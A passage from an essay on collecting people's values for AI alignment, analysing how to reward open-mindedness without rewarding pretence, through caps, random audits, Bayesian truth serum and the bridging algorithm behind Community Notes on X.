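A low cap limits the benefit as much as the damage, so the better argument for it is that fewer people will bother to pretend. Suppose 40 of the sincere participants display openness whatever it earns them, because that is how they normally behave. If all 40 strategic participants would pretend for a weight of 3 but only four would for a weight of 1.2, the sincere have 54% of the influence at the higher weight and 62.5% at the lower one.

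This works only for displays that sincere people would make anyway, because a smaller reward also puts them off burdensome ones.

The evaluator could judge arguments without considering who made them, much as the moral graph ranks values without ranking participants. A pretender with a good argument then does no harm, and feigning open-mindedness gains no influence. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a related design in which people must justify their ratings of an AI's answers with principles from a fixed list. The AI learns how well answers satisfy each principle and how to combine the principles.

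People would still try to influence the judgments about arguments. The simplest trick is to submit the same argument many times in different words, which AI makes easy. Conitzer and colleagues describe how near-copies can distort a vote. If 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split 26% to 26%, letting the Indian restaurant win with 48%. Copies of an argument could split its support or make it look more popular than it is, depending on how the evaluator counts. Some voting rules prevent copies from changing the result, and an evaluator who weighs arguments would need a similar rule.

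Some things that ought to count, such as a nurse's years of experience on a ward, are also hard to express as an argument.

**Random audits.** The evaluator could check a few people thoroughly, for example by reading their old writing and talking to people who know them, instead of checking everyone superficially. Faking raises a person's weight from 1 to 3, but suppose anyone an audit exposes as a pretender loses all their weight. If *q* is the chance that a pretender is exposed, their expected weight is 3(1 − *q*), which is less than 1 only if *q* is above two thirds. Audits hardly seem able to expose that many pretenders.

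They work much better with a low cap. If openness can earn a weight of at most 1.2, a one in six chance of exposure is enough. With made-up figures, the ten-topic test described earlier caught 93% of pretenders, so giving it to one in five participants would expose about 19% of pretenders.

Audits like these punish pretence with a loss of influence, so the people who most want influence also have the most to lose. This gives the audits an advantage over tests that rely on effort or disapproval, because a stronger desire for influence doesn't make a pretender harder to deter.

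The penalty would also punish some sincere participants. The same test wrongly flagged 10% of them, so auditing one in five would leave 2% of sincere participants with no say. Auditors also need the kind of evidence that a pretender can't prepare in advance, which even experienced tribunals struggle to find. The penalty would do little to deter an organiser who can replace each exposed participant with another invented one.

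**Bayesian truth serum.** The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed this scoring method in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score for an answer} = \log\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{typical prediction of that share}}$$

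People also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose the question is whether an argument changed your mind. If 30% say yes and the typical prediction was 20%, everyone who said yes gets log(1.5), or about 0.41, and everyone who said no gets log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13.

The method relies on people treating their own reaction as a clue to other people's. Someone moved by the argument will think it more persuasive than others expect, so "yes" should seem to them the answer most likely to be surprisingly common, and the same goes for "no" among people it left unmoved. Prelec proved that, in a large group with shared background assumptions, an honest answer earns the most on average if everyone else is honest.

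The proof assumes that people care only about their score. If honesty is worth $2 more than lying but a "yes" also brings triple weight, a pretender will give up the $2. The evaluator could base weight on the score instead of the answer, but that would reward honesty rather than openness, and a person who truthfully reported that no argument ever moved them would do well. An organised group could also exploit the formula if its members all said yes and predicted that few others would. The method seems more useful for a survey whose results won't affect anyone's influence, such as one that asks how many participants have ever faked a concession.

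Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would predict how people would respond to arguments they have never heard, so it would not have to rely on displays of open-mindedness. With a good enough model of a person, it could predict their responses to thousands of arguments, including ones where a pretender would never risk conceding. It could also compare what they would do with and without a reward.

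But the AI has to learn about people from some kind of data. If it learns from posts, interviews and public arguments, a pretender can perform in them, and the model will predict the performance. Data from before anyone knew about the scheme would be better, and so would private conversations, but people may start performing in private too once they know that an AI is reading their messages to decide how much influence they get. The most informative data are therefore those that people never expected an evaluator to see, and using them without permission would be a serious invasion of privacy.

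Current models also seem far from good enough, judging by how poorly they predicted changes of mind on r/ChangeMyView. But they were given only a post and a reply, and a model with years of someone's messages might do better.

### A rule that people already use

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a large working system that gives people influence according to their behaviour. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. According to X's public guide, newcomers can only rate notes at first, and they earn the right to write them by giving ratings that match each note's eventual verdict. The system's final calculation also excludes ratings from people who have matched the verdict too rarely.

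The verdict doesn't come from a simple majority. The system estimates each rating as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where μ is the overall average, *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generous rater *u* is, and *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the system infers from who agrees with whom. In practice, this scale often resembles left and right. What remains, *i<sub>n</sub>*, is the note's appeal across the divide, and X usually shows the note to everyone if this reaches about 0.4.

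Suppose raters sit at −1 or +1, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and μ is 0.5. If everyone at +1 rates a note helpful and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful, an *f<sub>n</sub>* of 0.5 explains all the ratings and *i<sub>n</sub>* is 0. If both sides rate it helpful, *f<sub>n</sub>* is 0 and *i<sub>n</sub>* is 0.5, so the note appears. The real calculation is more complicated, but the idea is the same.

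Volunteers therefore gain nothing by saying they are open-minded, and a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. An evaluator could borrow that requirement for support by giving more weight to values that people with opposing views accept. One side would then find it harder to push its own values through, however open-minded its members seemed.

The reward for matching the verdict is less reassuring. Experts whose reputation depends on being right often do best by saying what everyone already expects, and this reward creates a similar incentive. A volunteer who sees a flaw that others will miss does better to rate the note the way the others will. A pretender can also build a good record on notes they don't care about and use the influence on the few they do, like someone who concedes on decoy questions. In principle, a patient group could even rate like its opponents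 for months, so that the system placed it on their side, and then supply the "opposing" support that its own notes need.

*Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated notes and raters. The algorithm withheld a substantial share of the helpful notes even without manipulation, and a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could stop particular helpful notes from appearing. Because the raters were simulated, the study doesn't show how often this happens on X. But it points to a weakness of any rule that requires agreement between opposing sides, because a small group can block a result more easily than it can create one. If an AI's values depended on such a rule, a group that liked the AI's existing behaviour could protect that behaviour by refusing to agree to any alternative.
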